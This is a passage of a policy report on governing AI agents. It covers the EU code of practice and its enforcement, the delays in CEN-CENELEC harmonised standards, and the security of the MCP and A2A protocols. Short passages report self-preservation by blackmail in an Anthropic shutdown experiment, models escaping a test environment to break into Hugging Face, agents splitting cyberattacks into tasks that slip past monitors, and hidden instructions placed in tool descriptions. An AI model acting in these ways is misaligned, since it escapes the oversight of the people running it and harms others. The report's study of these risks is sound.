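The evidence of unequal access is strong, and the Commission had itself announced the most important part of it. It is harder to show how much the access changed the text. Google and Microsoft got what they wanted on discrimination, and the chairs softened several copyright duties to "reasonable efforts" after industry objections. But the code kept outside evaluation, which the companies had lobbied against. The campaigners also wrote before the final version appeared and relied partly on anonymous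 sources from one side of the dispute.

In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025), Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the final weeks of drafting. Oueslati later co-wrote *Regulating AI Agents*, so the two criticisms of the code are not entirely independent. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that other participants praised the process as inclusive but said its pace and the technical knowledge it required were a barrier.

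### The companies' complaint that the code went beyond the law

The companies thought the chairs had asked for too much. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and Google and Microsoft wrote that its requirements exceeded the scope of the Act. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, called the emerging rules unnecessary and possibly dangerous. Euronews (2025) reported that the US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

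The Act supports the companies on one point, because its article on the duties for top models requires developers to evaluate their models and test them against attack, but not to hire outsiders to do so. However, the article also requires methods that reflect the state of the art. The chairs had to specify what that meant, since companies would have learned nothing new about how to comply from a code that only repeated the Act. Companies that considered outside testing unnecessary could also refuse the code and prove their compliance in another way.

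Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thought the cost argument was weak. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, he judged that large companies could mostly meet even the most demanding requirements, though he had other criticisms of the draft.

### Who signed

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the code and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a participant's account of the process. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports that Amazon also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. The Commission and the AI Board approved the code in August.

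Most of the large Western developers signed the code, although several had fought it. The Do Not Track group had failed because advertisers could walk out and keep tracking people. By contrast, a model developer that refuses the European code is still bound by the AI Act and has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. Signatories get what the European Commission describes as less paperwork and more legal certainty. In terms of Farrell and Simcoe's model, the law had lowered the payoff from having no agreement, though Meta evidently still preferred that to signing.

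The threat of refusal may nevertheless have weakened the code before anyone signed it. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the large companies stayed out, so the drafters had to offer enough to get them to sign. Companies always have this kind of leverage over a voluntary code addressed to them, and the law behind the code limits it but does not remove it.

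### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not punish anyone for breaking the rules on general-purpose models during their first year. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to correct a problem and restrict a model's access to the European market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Hill (2025) explains in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that enforcement starts a year later, in August 2027, for models that were already on the market when the rules began.

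The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler says the office now expects companies to have checked whether the rules apply to them, prepared their documents, and either signed the code or found another way to comply with each of its three chapters. Developers of the most capable models also received questions about systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

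The AI Office also opened channels for public complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models. If a developer's documentation leaves out a weakness that matters for an invoice agent, the system integrator can now report the omission to an authority that can fine the developer, though the integrator might hesitate to complain about a supplier it cannot easily replace.

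In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its autonomous models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Act requires developers of top models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but in November 2024 the drafters of the code had listed what counts as a serious incident among their open questions.

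### What the code requires for agents

The chairs wrote in the November draft that models used in agentic systems might require a new set of measures, and they said almost the same in the March draft. But the final code deals with agents mainly through its rules on models.

Those rules do cover several features that make agents risky. The possible sources of systemic risk listed in the November draft already included autonomy, long-term planning, access to tools, resistance to having one's goals changed, and collusion with other AI systems. Under the final code, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, developers must look for unexpected abilities and assess how a model behaves with tools and surrounding software, not just how it answers single questions. For example, a developer might give the model a long task, a web browser and a set of passwords, and see whether it uses a password it does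 not need.

Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, welcomed the code as the first governance framework to recognise risks from interactions between agents. They also pointed out that testing agents one at a time has limits, because agents that seem safe separately have carried out cyberattacks by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks. One agent might list a company's software while another looks up known flaws in it, and neither request would set off a monitor. Developers covered by the code could test for this with several copies of their own model, but an agent in use will also interact with agents built on other companies' models. The paper therefore also called for shared infrastructure, such as agent identifiers and central incident reports.

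### The gaps found by *Regulating AI Agents*

The code applies only to the company that trains the model, and most of its safety chapter applies only to systemic risks. Gardhouse and colleagues discuss two Anthropic experiments that show what these limits leave out. In one, a Claude-based agent in a simulated company learned from emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they dropped the plan. Under the code, a developer that found such behaviour would have to consider it as a loss-of-control risk.

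In the other experiment, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did much better there, but lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console. Such failures are not systemic risks, but a business that buys an agent is far more likely to suffer one than to face blackmail. The invoice agent that pays a fraudster would also fall well below the code's threshold.

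The Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems do not normally cover an agent that pays invoices. Under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer would not be enough if the same documents suggest that such uses are feasible. The guidelines could bring many general office agents under the stricter rules, though a 2026 amendment has postponed those rules until at least December 2027.

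Even then, Gardhouse and colleagues argue, the rules suit agents badly because the accuracy they require is hard to define for many agent tasks. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, for instance, has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. The Act also pays relatively little attention to deliberate misuse, but the code has extensive requirements for preventing misuse and protecting against cyberattacks. Privacy rules written for one setting are difficult to apply to an agent that moves personal information between someone's work and private life. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act does little to ensure that people benefit equally from agents or that agents treat them fairly.

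Their central criticism concerns what they call the "many hands" problem. The Act and the code assume that responsibility can follow clear roles, with the developer passing information down the chain. This works for some risks. For example, a developer can prevent a model from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than hundreds of integrators working separately. But assessment of the risks that come from an integrator's choice of tools must be ongoing once the agent is in use. The integrator and the deployer are in the best position to do this, and neither has any duties under the code. A developer could therefore meet every commitment in the code while the integrator lets the invoice agent change bank details without asking anyone.

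Enforcement is divided in the same way. The AI Office supervises model developers, while national authorities supervise most finished systems. If a college's admissions agent rejected good applicants, the cause might be a weakness in the model, which the AI Office would handle, or the integrator's instructions, which a national authority would handle. Investigators may not know which until they have examined both. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact points for market supervision, according to figures from the European Parliament's research service that Gao cites.

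Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that occasional inspections can keep up with agents whose behaviour changes with each new tool or task, and that governments can hire enough people with the technical skill to supervise them. They want regulators to monitor agents in use and to be able to intervene when necessary. That would require access to integrators' and deployers' logs, which the code's drafters had no mandate to demand. The code is meant to serve only until European harmonised standards are ready to replace it.

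## 2021 to 2026: European harmonised standards and the cost of consensus

The European code of practice leaves out system integrators, but other parts of the AI Act apply to them. An integrator that sells an agent for sorting college applications is the provider of a high-risk system. The Act states the provider's duties, such as keeping logs and enabling human oversight, only in general terms. Since 1985, the EU has usually kept its product laws general and left the technical detail to harmonised standards.

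Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) writes these standards for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies from 34 countries, set it up in June 2021. The Commission's request to them covers only high-risk systems, so the resulting standards will not replace the code for general-purpose models.

### From request to citation

The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request that lists what the standards must cover. JTC 21 gives each topic to a working group, which drafts a text by consensus and may put it to a committee ballot. The draft then goes to public enquiry, when anyone can comment through a national standards body. Once the group has dealt with the comments, the national bodies normally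 hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish the standard.

Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21's work as observers. They explain the law to the experts but have no vote and write none of the text. The Commission's power comes mainly after publication, when its staff check the standard against criteria such as reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. National governments and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

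A standard has no legal effect under the Act until the Commission cites it. From then on, a company that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", but only for the requirements the standard covers, as the Commission noted in its revised request. If the integrator of the admissions agent followed a cited standard on logging, it would not have to prove separately that its logs complied with the Act. It would still have to show that the college's staff could oversee the agent properly.

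### Planned and actual delivery

The committee has missed every overall deadline. The original deadline was April 2025, according to slides published by the Council of the EU. That month, Euronews reported that the work would run into 2026.

| When | Decision or forecast | Expected delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The Commission's first request, made before the Act was final | April 2025 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC say they will miss a target of August 2025 | 2026 |
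| October 2025 | Exceptional measures to speed up drafting | End of 2026 |
| June 2026 | Project schedules for cybersecurity and logging | January and May 2027 |

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the October measures. The two organisations' technical boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. The boards also decided to skip the formal vote on a standard if its public enquiry had a positive result. JTC 21 would address any comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it would start preparing straight after publication.

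Normally, a consumer group that finds a serious gap in a standard during the enquiry can hope to see it closed before the vote. Under the October measures, the standard could be published and even cited with the gap still in it. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and stressed that the enquiry remained open to everyone. According to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025), several key people involved had already opposed the move.

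EN 18286 sets quality management requirements for organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first published standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, gives its adoption date as 12 July 2026 and its citation date as 14 October.

The other main standards are further behind. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to enquiry in May 2026. The project records for logging (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*) and cybersecurity (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*) show when each draft was due to reach enquiry. The remaining entries below come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 data sheet by Luxembourg's standards service.

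| Standard | Due at public enquiry | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | No date published | Cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | No date published | At enquiry from May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 27 August 2025 | At enquiry from 7 May 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| Logging | 12 February 2025 | At enquiry from 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
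| Transparency, human oversight, bias, data quality, conformity assessment | No date published | Under development in July 2026 |

The logging draft was therefore more than 15 months late in reaching public enquiry, and the cybersecurity draft more than eight.

### Who takes part

More than 300 experts from 24 countries attended JTC 21's plenary meeting in Stavanger in May 2025, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025). Another 1,000 or more followed the work in national committees. National bodies from 34 countries can vote, so at least ten of those countries had no expert at the meeting. The figures do not show how many experts each country sent, so they cannot settle whether a few countries dominate.

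There is more evidence about which sectors the committee's members come from, but it conflicts. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found the committee heavily skewed towards the technology industry. In a sample of just over 140 members, it counted 23 academics (16 per cent) and 13 people from civil society (9 per cent). The Commission replied by citing a questionnaire, launched in March 2025 by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

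Both counts could be roughly right if they classify people differently. An independent consultant counts towards the non-industry half in the questionnaire, but may work for a technology company. For this reason, Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for consultants to disclose their clients. Outsiders cannot check either figure, because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. The questionnaire results are on the same closed platform, and the Commission gave no response rate.

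The number of participants also doesn't show how much time each can spend on the work. At a CEN-CENELEC (2026) seminar in January, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that only "professional" standardisers could afford to take part. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, but at a small firm that engineer may be half the development team, and a university researcher may get little credit for drafting clauses. In its 2025 evaluation of the standards system, the Commission found that long projects, their cost and a lack of standardisation skills were among the main obstacles, even for organisations that received EU money.

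### The four funded organisations

EU law gives a special place to four organisations that represent groups with little presence in industry committees. The Commission's average yearly grants to them cover all their work on standards, not just AI:

| Organisation | Represents | Average yearly EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk, quality management and conformity assessment |
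| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

The grants cover most of these organisations' costs, according to the Commission, but do not give them a vote. ETUC can issue a formal opinion on a standard, which it described as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". To influence the vote, it would have to persuade the national bodies one at a time, and it does not have 34 experts to send to them.

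They can have more influence during drafting. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* describes how internal ballots on two drafts in June 2025 prompted ETUC to convene its own experts and send the working group joint comments. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC says it contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning. Small Business Standards leads the group that wrote that standard, and the group was the first to finish. This is only one case, on an easier subject than most, but it counts against the idea that including weaker parties is what delays a committee.

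### Industry expertise and closed meetings

The Commission defended the role of industry by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes detailed knowledge of how AI systems work, that companies have most of that knowledge, and that they will also be the main users of the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems. CEN and CENELEC say that JTC 21 has had the widest participation of any European work on AI standards.

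The need for expertise justifies including company engineers, since people who have never built a logging system would probably write a poor standard for one, but it doesn't justify concealing who employs them. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents inside the organisations that cooperate with them. Their code of conduct also bars participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

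The secrecy matters more because harmonised standards form part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2016. In 2024 the Court held that the public interest required the Commission to disclose them. Corporate Europe Observatory argued in its July 2025 complaint to the Ombudsman that the drafting process should be open too. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the rulings do not cover drafts or minutes. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. On this view, the public cannot see who argued for what, either while a standard can still change or after it has become law.

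The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants. In her decision of 25 November, summarised in the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She found that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to include more of civil society. She still urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness and made a series of suggestions.

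### How late standards postponed the law

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By then, a company would have had one published standard and no cited ones. The EU responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the admissions agent, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

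In the recitals, which set out the reasons for the law, legislators blamed late standards and guidance, as well as member states' delay in setting up national authorities. They argued that these delays would make compliance cost much more than expected. Faster drafting by the committee would therefore not have been enough to make the original date workable.

The postponement may have a lasting effect on some products. A company that has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. An admissions agent launched in November 2027 could benefit from this, although it might be hard to say when adding a tool or updating the underlying model significantly changes an agent's design.

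Critics of the Act were not satisfied either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the demands on high-risk systems were excessive to begin with and that the EU had mostly just given itself more time. The new dates leave the committee little margin. The Commission took about three months to cite the quality management standard after it was adopted. If CEN and CENELEC publish the logging standard on schedule in May 2027 and the Commission takes as long to cite it, companies will have about three months to adapt before the duties begin. Another delay like the last one would push the standard past the deadline.

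The AI Act was supposed to set a date after which companies had to comply with or without a standard, so that they could not hold out as the Do Not Track advertisers had. In the Omnibus, legislators postponed that date. A company that dislikes the duties now has some reason to hope that slow drafting will lead to another delay, and the deadline puts less pressure on companies if they expect one. The explanations from the Commission and the committee contain no sign that any company stalled on purpose.

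The Commission could reduce this risk by writing "common specifications", its own substitute for missing or inadequate standards. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead. In October it proposed changing the general law on standards. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the changes would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission may use common specifications, and let other standards organisations contribute.

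### How much of the delay came from consensus

That proposal aims to cut the average time to produce a European standard from six years to four. JTC 21 published its first requested standard about three years after the request, so it was late mainly by comparison with its timetable. The request allowed about two years, a year less than an ordinary ISO or IEC project gets, so even a committee that agreed easily might have missed the April 2025 deadline.

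The committee also started before the law was finished. The Act entered into force in August 2024, about nine months before the standards were due, and the Commission did not issue its revised request until 2025. The Commission first reviewed the drafts in full in February 2025, when about a dozen officials found problems with their technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. These problems would take a lot of work to correct in the two months before the deadline, and they had little to do with rival companies refusing to compromise.

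JTC 21 could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, had published in 2023. The Commission judged it unsuitable for the Act because the two differed in their aims and in how they defined risk. ISO management standards generally treat risk as something that affects an organisation's objectives, while the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. A company could manage the risks to its own objectives well and still reject good applicants unfairly.

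The Council's slides list three further reasons for the delay: the technical complexity of standards that were the first of their kind, the time needed for consensus, and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard. The order in which the drafts were finished gives some support to the first reason, since the earliest covers an organisation's procedures and does not require measuring an AI system's behaviour. But the logging draft came after the cybersecurity draft, even though recording what a system does probably raises fewer unsolved scientific problems than defending it against attack.

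Consensus certainly took some of the time. Both drafts in the June 2025 ballots drew a substantial number of comments, which the working group had to resolve in meetings. The October measures offer a rough test of how much time this took. Within about seven months of the decision to give the most delayed drafts to a small group, at least three drafts had gone to public enquiry, including one that had been overdue since February 2025. The small group may not account for all of this progress, because on 30 September the technical boards had also stopped JTC 21 from taking on unrelated projects, and the Commission was pressing for standards that CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* calls "long-overdue".

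The dates suggest that seeking consensus added months to each standard, much as Simcoe found at the IETF, but that the short timetable and the unfinished law account for more of the gap between the plan and the result. Skipping the formal vote could recover some of those months, but the committee would still have had no final text of the law in 2023.

### Agents on the committees' lists

None of the main projects in Luxembourg's July 2026 list has agents in its title. The list names only 17 of the 35 standards that JTC 21 had under development and 13 of SC 42's 48, so either committee could also have a smaller project on agents that the list omits.

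The September 2025 decision made it difficult for JTC 21 to start a new standard. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that the boards accepted that some new proposals met a real market need, but postponed all those outside the Commission's request until the working group concerned had resolved the enquiry comments on its requested standards. The group responsible for logging could not have reached that point before the second half of 2026. The Omnibus then called for further standards to help manufacturers that must comply with both the AI Act and other product laws, and this work will take up the same experts' time.

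General standards can still apply to agents. The logging standard would cover the admissions agent, and SC 42 has projects on logging, human oversight, testing and what an incident report should contain. These could help an investigator reconstruct why the agent rejected an applicant. The accuracy projects on the list are less useful, since their titles refer to natural language processing and computer vision rather than to the proper completion of long tasks.

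Agents are also hard to cover with harmonised standards. The Commission's checklist calls for reproducible tests and for requirements about the product, not the competence or resources of the company behind it. Reed and colleagues cite research on "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's behaviour changes as it accumulates interactions, and point out that an agent may recruit other AI systems its user doesn't know about. An admissions agent might pass a test in June and behave differently by December, after thousands of applications and a change in the tools the college lets it use. A standard could require the integrator to repeat the test, but the integrator would need the college's logs to know when.

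## 2024 to 2026: agent protocols and security guidance written in the open

While JTC 21 was working on its logging standard, software companies settled, without a formal committee, how agents connect to tools and to one another. Each of the two most widely used protocols began as one company's specification, published with working code. Competitors adopted it, and a foundation later took control. The better known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's software kits get more than 400 million downloads a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems make many such downloads, so the figure is a better guide to growth than to the number of users.

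### What the protocols do

MCP connects an agent to its tools. Without a shared protocol, five agents that use the same twenty tools need a hundred separate connections. MCP reduces this to 25 adapters, one for each agent and each tool. In the invoice example, the accounting package would have an "MCP server", a program that describes what the package can do in words a language model can read. The agent's software would include an "MCP client", which fetches this description and passes on the model's commands.

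Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another. Google announced it in April 2025 with more than fifty partners, according to Techzine. An agent publishes an "agent card" with its abilities and contact details, and another agent reads the card before handing over a task, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). The manufacturer's agent could find a discrepancy through MCP and then use A2A to ask the supplier's agent for a corrected invoice. Each task has a state, such as submitted, working, completed or failed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a company can put a check at each change of state.

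Payment protocols are meant to show a bank or shop that a person approved what an agent is buying. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, released in September 2025, the user approves digitally signed "mandates" that record what the agent may buy. Later that month, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol to handle checkout between an agent and a shop. Mastercard has since published its Verifiable Intent framework.

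In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar treats Google's and Mastercard's designs as contributions to a common standard. Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. He wants every agent to have an identity that others can verify, limits set by a person, and authority that the person can withdraw. He warns that the American card industry adopted chips only after fraud losses had passed $16 billion. His organisation develops such standards, so he has an interest in the argument, but the delay he describes is a real risk when no company can fix a problem alone.

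### From one company to a foundation

A company has good reason to avoid a protocol that its competitor can change at will. On 23 June 2025, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software, announced that Google had handed it A2A (Linux Foundation, 2025). That December it set up the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which began with MCP; goose, an agent program from the payments company Block; and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving instructions to coding agents. A2A moved to the AAIF in August 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026).

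In Farrell and Saloner's terms, this was market leadership with a committee added later. Anthropic launched MCP, and its competitors followed because a common protocol was worth more to them than separate ones. Moving MCP to a foundation made adopting it more attractive by reducing the risk that Anthropic would later exploit adopters. The companies also had less to fight over than the two invoice firms did, because the main protocols do different jobs. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) describes them as layers of one stack rather than rivals. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol did compete with A2A, and IBM merged it into A2A in 2025.

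### Adding a login after release

The first version of MCP did not require a login. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that Anthropic designed the protocol for one application, such as its Claude desktop program, to connect to a server on the same computer. A login adds little there, since the user already controls the server. Companies then began to put MCP servers on the internet, where anyone who finds the address of a server without a login can use it. If the server belongs to an accounting package, a stranger could read the accounts.

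In March 2025 the maintainers adopted OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. A login service, called the authorisation server, asks the user for approval and issues a token that temporarily permits certain actions. The agent presents the token instead of the user's password.

Eight days later, Aaron Parecki, an identity specialist at the login company Okta, objected in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* that the new text seemed to make every tool's server handle logins itself (Parecki, 2025). He wanted to let servers use a separate login service, such as one a company already ran for its staff. A contributor with the username localden (2025) submitted a formal proposal along these lines on 7 April. The maintainers included the change in the 18 June version, and Parecki (2025) thanked the many people who had joined the discussions.

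The June version also tied each token to one server. The agent's software has to name the server the token is for, and each server has to refuse tokens issued for other servers. Otherwise, a dishonest tool provider that received the agent's token might try to use it at the bank.

The fix was published 76 days after Parecki's article. The IETF standards that Simcoe studied took more than two years on average, but MCP's maintainers could move faster because they mostly adopted parts that the IETF had already written, including one standard that Parecki had co-written.

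The maintainers took longer to deal with another design choice in the March version, which encouraged servers to let unknown programs register themselves. Normally, a developer registers a program with a service in advance so that the service can identify it when it requests access. The March version encouraged self-registration because an MCP server may receive requests from thousands of agents it has never seen. The server then has little evidence that a program is what it claims to be, and a user may approve an impostor.

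| Version of MCP | Main change to logins |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No login required |
| March 2025 | OAuth adopted, with self-registration encouraged |
| June 2025 | Separate login services supported, and tokens tied to one server |
| November 2025 | Programs should identify themselves through a web page they control, with self-registration as a fallback |
| July 2026 | Self-registration marked for retirement |

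Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements to authorization in the latest version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). For example, an agent's software must check which login service sent a reply, and may not reuse one service's credentials with another. According to Tabata, companies had already used all six in other OAuth systems for years. The protocol also introduced a formal policy for retiring old features so that software companies built on earlier versions doesn't suddenly break, though this keeps risky features in use for longer (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

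### What deployed servers do

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used internet search engines for security researchers to find 28,715 possible servers, then contacted each one and confirmed 7,973 working MCP servers. Of these, 40.55 per cent let anyone use their tools without a login, 29 per cent relied on fixed keys or tokens, and 30.45 per cent used OAuth.

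Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) makes login support optional, so the open servers were not necessarily breaking the rules. Many may also hold nothing worth protecting. Most of those the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records from a system intended for internal use.

Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one. On 114 of them, the login service accepted any return address from a program that registered itself. On 81, it did not enforce a check that the program collecting a token is the one that asked for it. The researchers tested only servers that allowed self-registration, and had to leave out 316 that were behind strict company access controls and may have been better protected, so these results do not apply to all MCP servers.

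They attribute the flaws partly to speed. The rules changed several times in about a year, and many developers seem to have built only what they needed to make a connection work. A missing security check does not stop an agent from using a tool, so a developer may never notice it. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, reports that servers still widely omit the June 2025 check that a token was issued for them, though it gives no figures.

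The choice of hosting company may affect whether a server requires a login more than the specification does. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, reached 76 servers listed in two public directories. A login was required by 53 of the 56 servers on Smithery, a hosting platform that handles logins for its customers, but by only 10 of the 20 hosted elsewhere. The sample is small, and careful developers may prefer Smithery, but the result fits what happened with payment cards.

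Logins also keep out researchers. Sohail wanted to scan the servers' tool descriptions for hidden instructions that could mislead an agent, but could scan only seven servers. The scan found no malicious instructions, but that is little evidence about the servers that required a login.

### Who decides at the Agentic AI Foundation

Companies can pay for influence over the foundation, but not for a vote on the text of MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page lists these fees for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

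| Level | Fee | Role in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, limited to eight members | A seat on the Governing Board and one on the Technical Committee |
| Gold | $200,000 | May put forward a candidate for a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on size | Takes part in working groups and can nominate people for committees |
| Associate | Free for approved non-profit, academic and government bodies | Takes part in community work, with no vote |

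The founding Platinum members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All eight places are taken, so no other company can buy a guaranteed board seat. The day after the launch, Carvalho (2025) complained on a W3C mailing list that the foundation looked like "a pay for access model".

The board sets the strategy and budget, while the committee reviews projects that want to join. A project needs votes from a majority of the whole committee, so five Platinum companies are enough, and the board then gives final approval. The project's developers do not have to be members. David Nalley, who chairs the board and works for Amazon Web Services, writes in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that anyone may watch the committee's meetings and that members at every level can join its seven working groups, on subjects such as identity, security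 and regulation.

The committee at first admitted only projects already in wide use. Surtani (2026), the foundation's chief technology officer, criticised this rule in *Catch Them Early* because a foundation that applies it "only ever admits work that has already won". By then, thousands of companies may depend on a bad design. Since September 2026 the foundation has also accepted early projects with working code and a named maintainer. These projects have a year to apply for the next level, which requires production use by two unrelated organisations.

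### How an outsider changes MCP

In July 2025, Model Context Protocol's maintainers introduced a formal procedure for changing the protocol. Suppose an engineer at a bank wants every payment command to carry the spending limit the customer set. Under the *SEP Guidelines*, the engineer first takes the idea to the working group responsible for that part of the protocol. If the group agrees to sponsor it, the engineer writes a detailed proposal and builds a working prototype. A proposal with no sponsor after 180 days goes dormant, but its author can revive it by finding one.

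The Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks, can accept the proposal, reject it or send it back with comments. If they accept it, the engineer writes the final text and completes an example implementation. Somebody must also write a test that covers every "must" and "should" in the proposal, apart from documented exceptions. The example has to pass the test before the change becomes final, but nobody has to run the test on the servers companies put online.

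The procedure is much easier to join than a European committee. The engineer needs only time and the ability to write code, and can take part without going through a national body or paying a membership fee. The prototype can also show that a design that looks good on paper does not work. However, a consumer group or regulator without programmers would have to find someone to build the prototype.

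MCP's founders also keep considerable power. According to the Model Context Protocol governance page, Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, although they are expected to explain their reasons publicly. The project's contributor rules reserved this role for its founders. An IETF chair cannot block a change this way, because other participants can appeal.

All positions in the Model Context Protocol's governance belong to individuals rather than companies, a rule that the governance proposal describes as protection against capture. The rule stops a company from replacing a maintainer who votes against its wishes, but maintainers are still not independent of the employers who pay for their work. The same is true of ISO's experts.

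Companies have used the procedures to cooperate quickly when they all stood to gain. In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly released an MCP extension that lets tools show charts and forms inside a conversation. Nalley reports that ChatGPT, Claude and two other products supported it a month later.

### OWASP's list of agent risks

The protocols specify how to make a connection, but an integrator also needs to know what could go wrong once the agent is running. OWASP, a non-profit whose volunteers publish free guidance on software security, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. More than 100 people and organisations contributed, including security researchers, companies that use agents, and suppliers of AI and security products.

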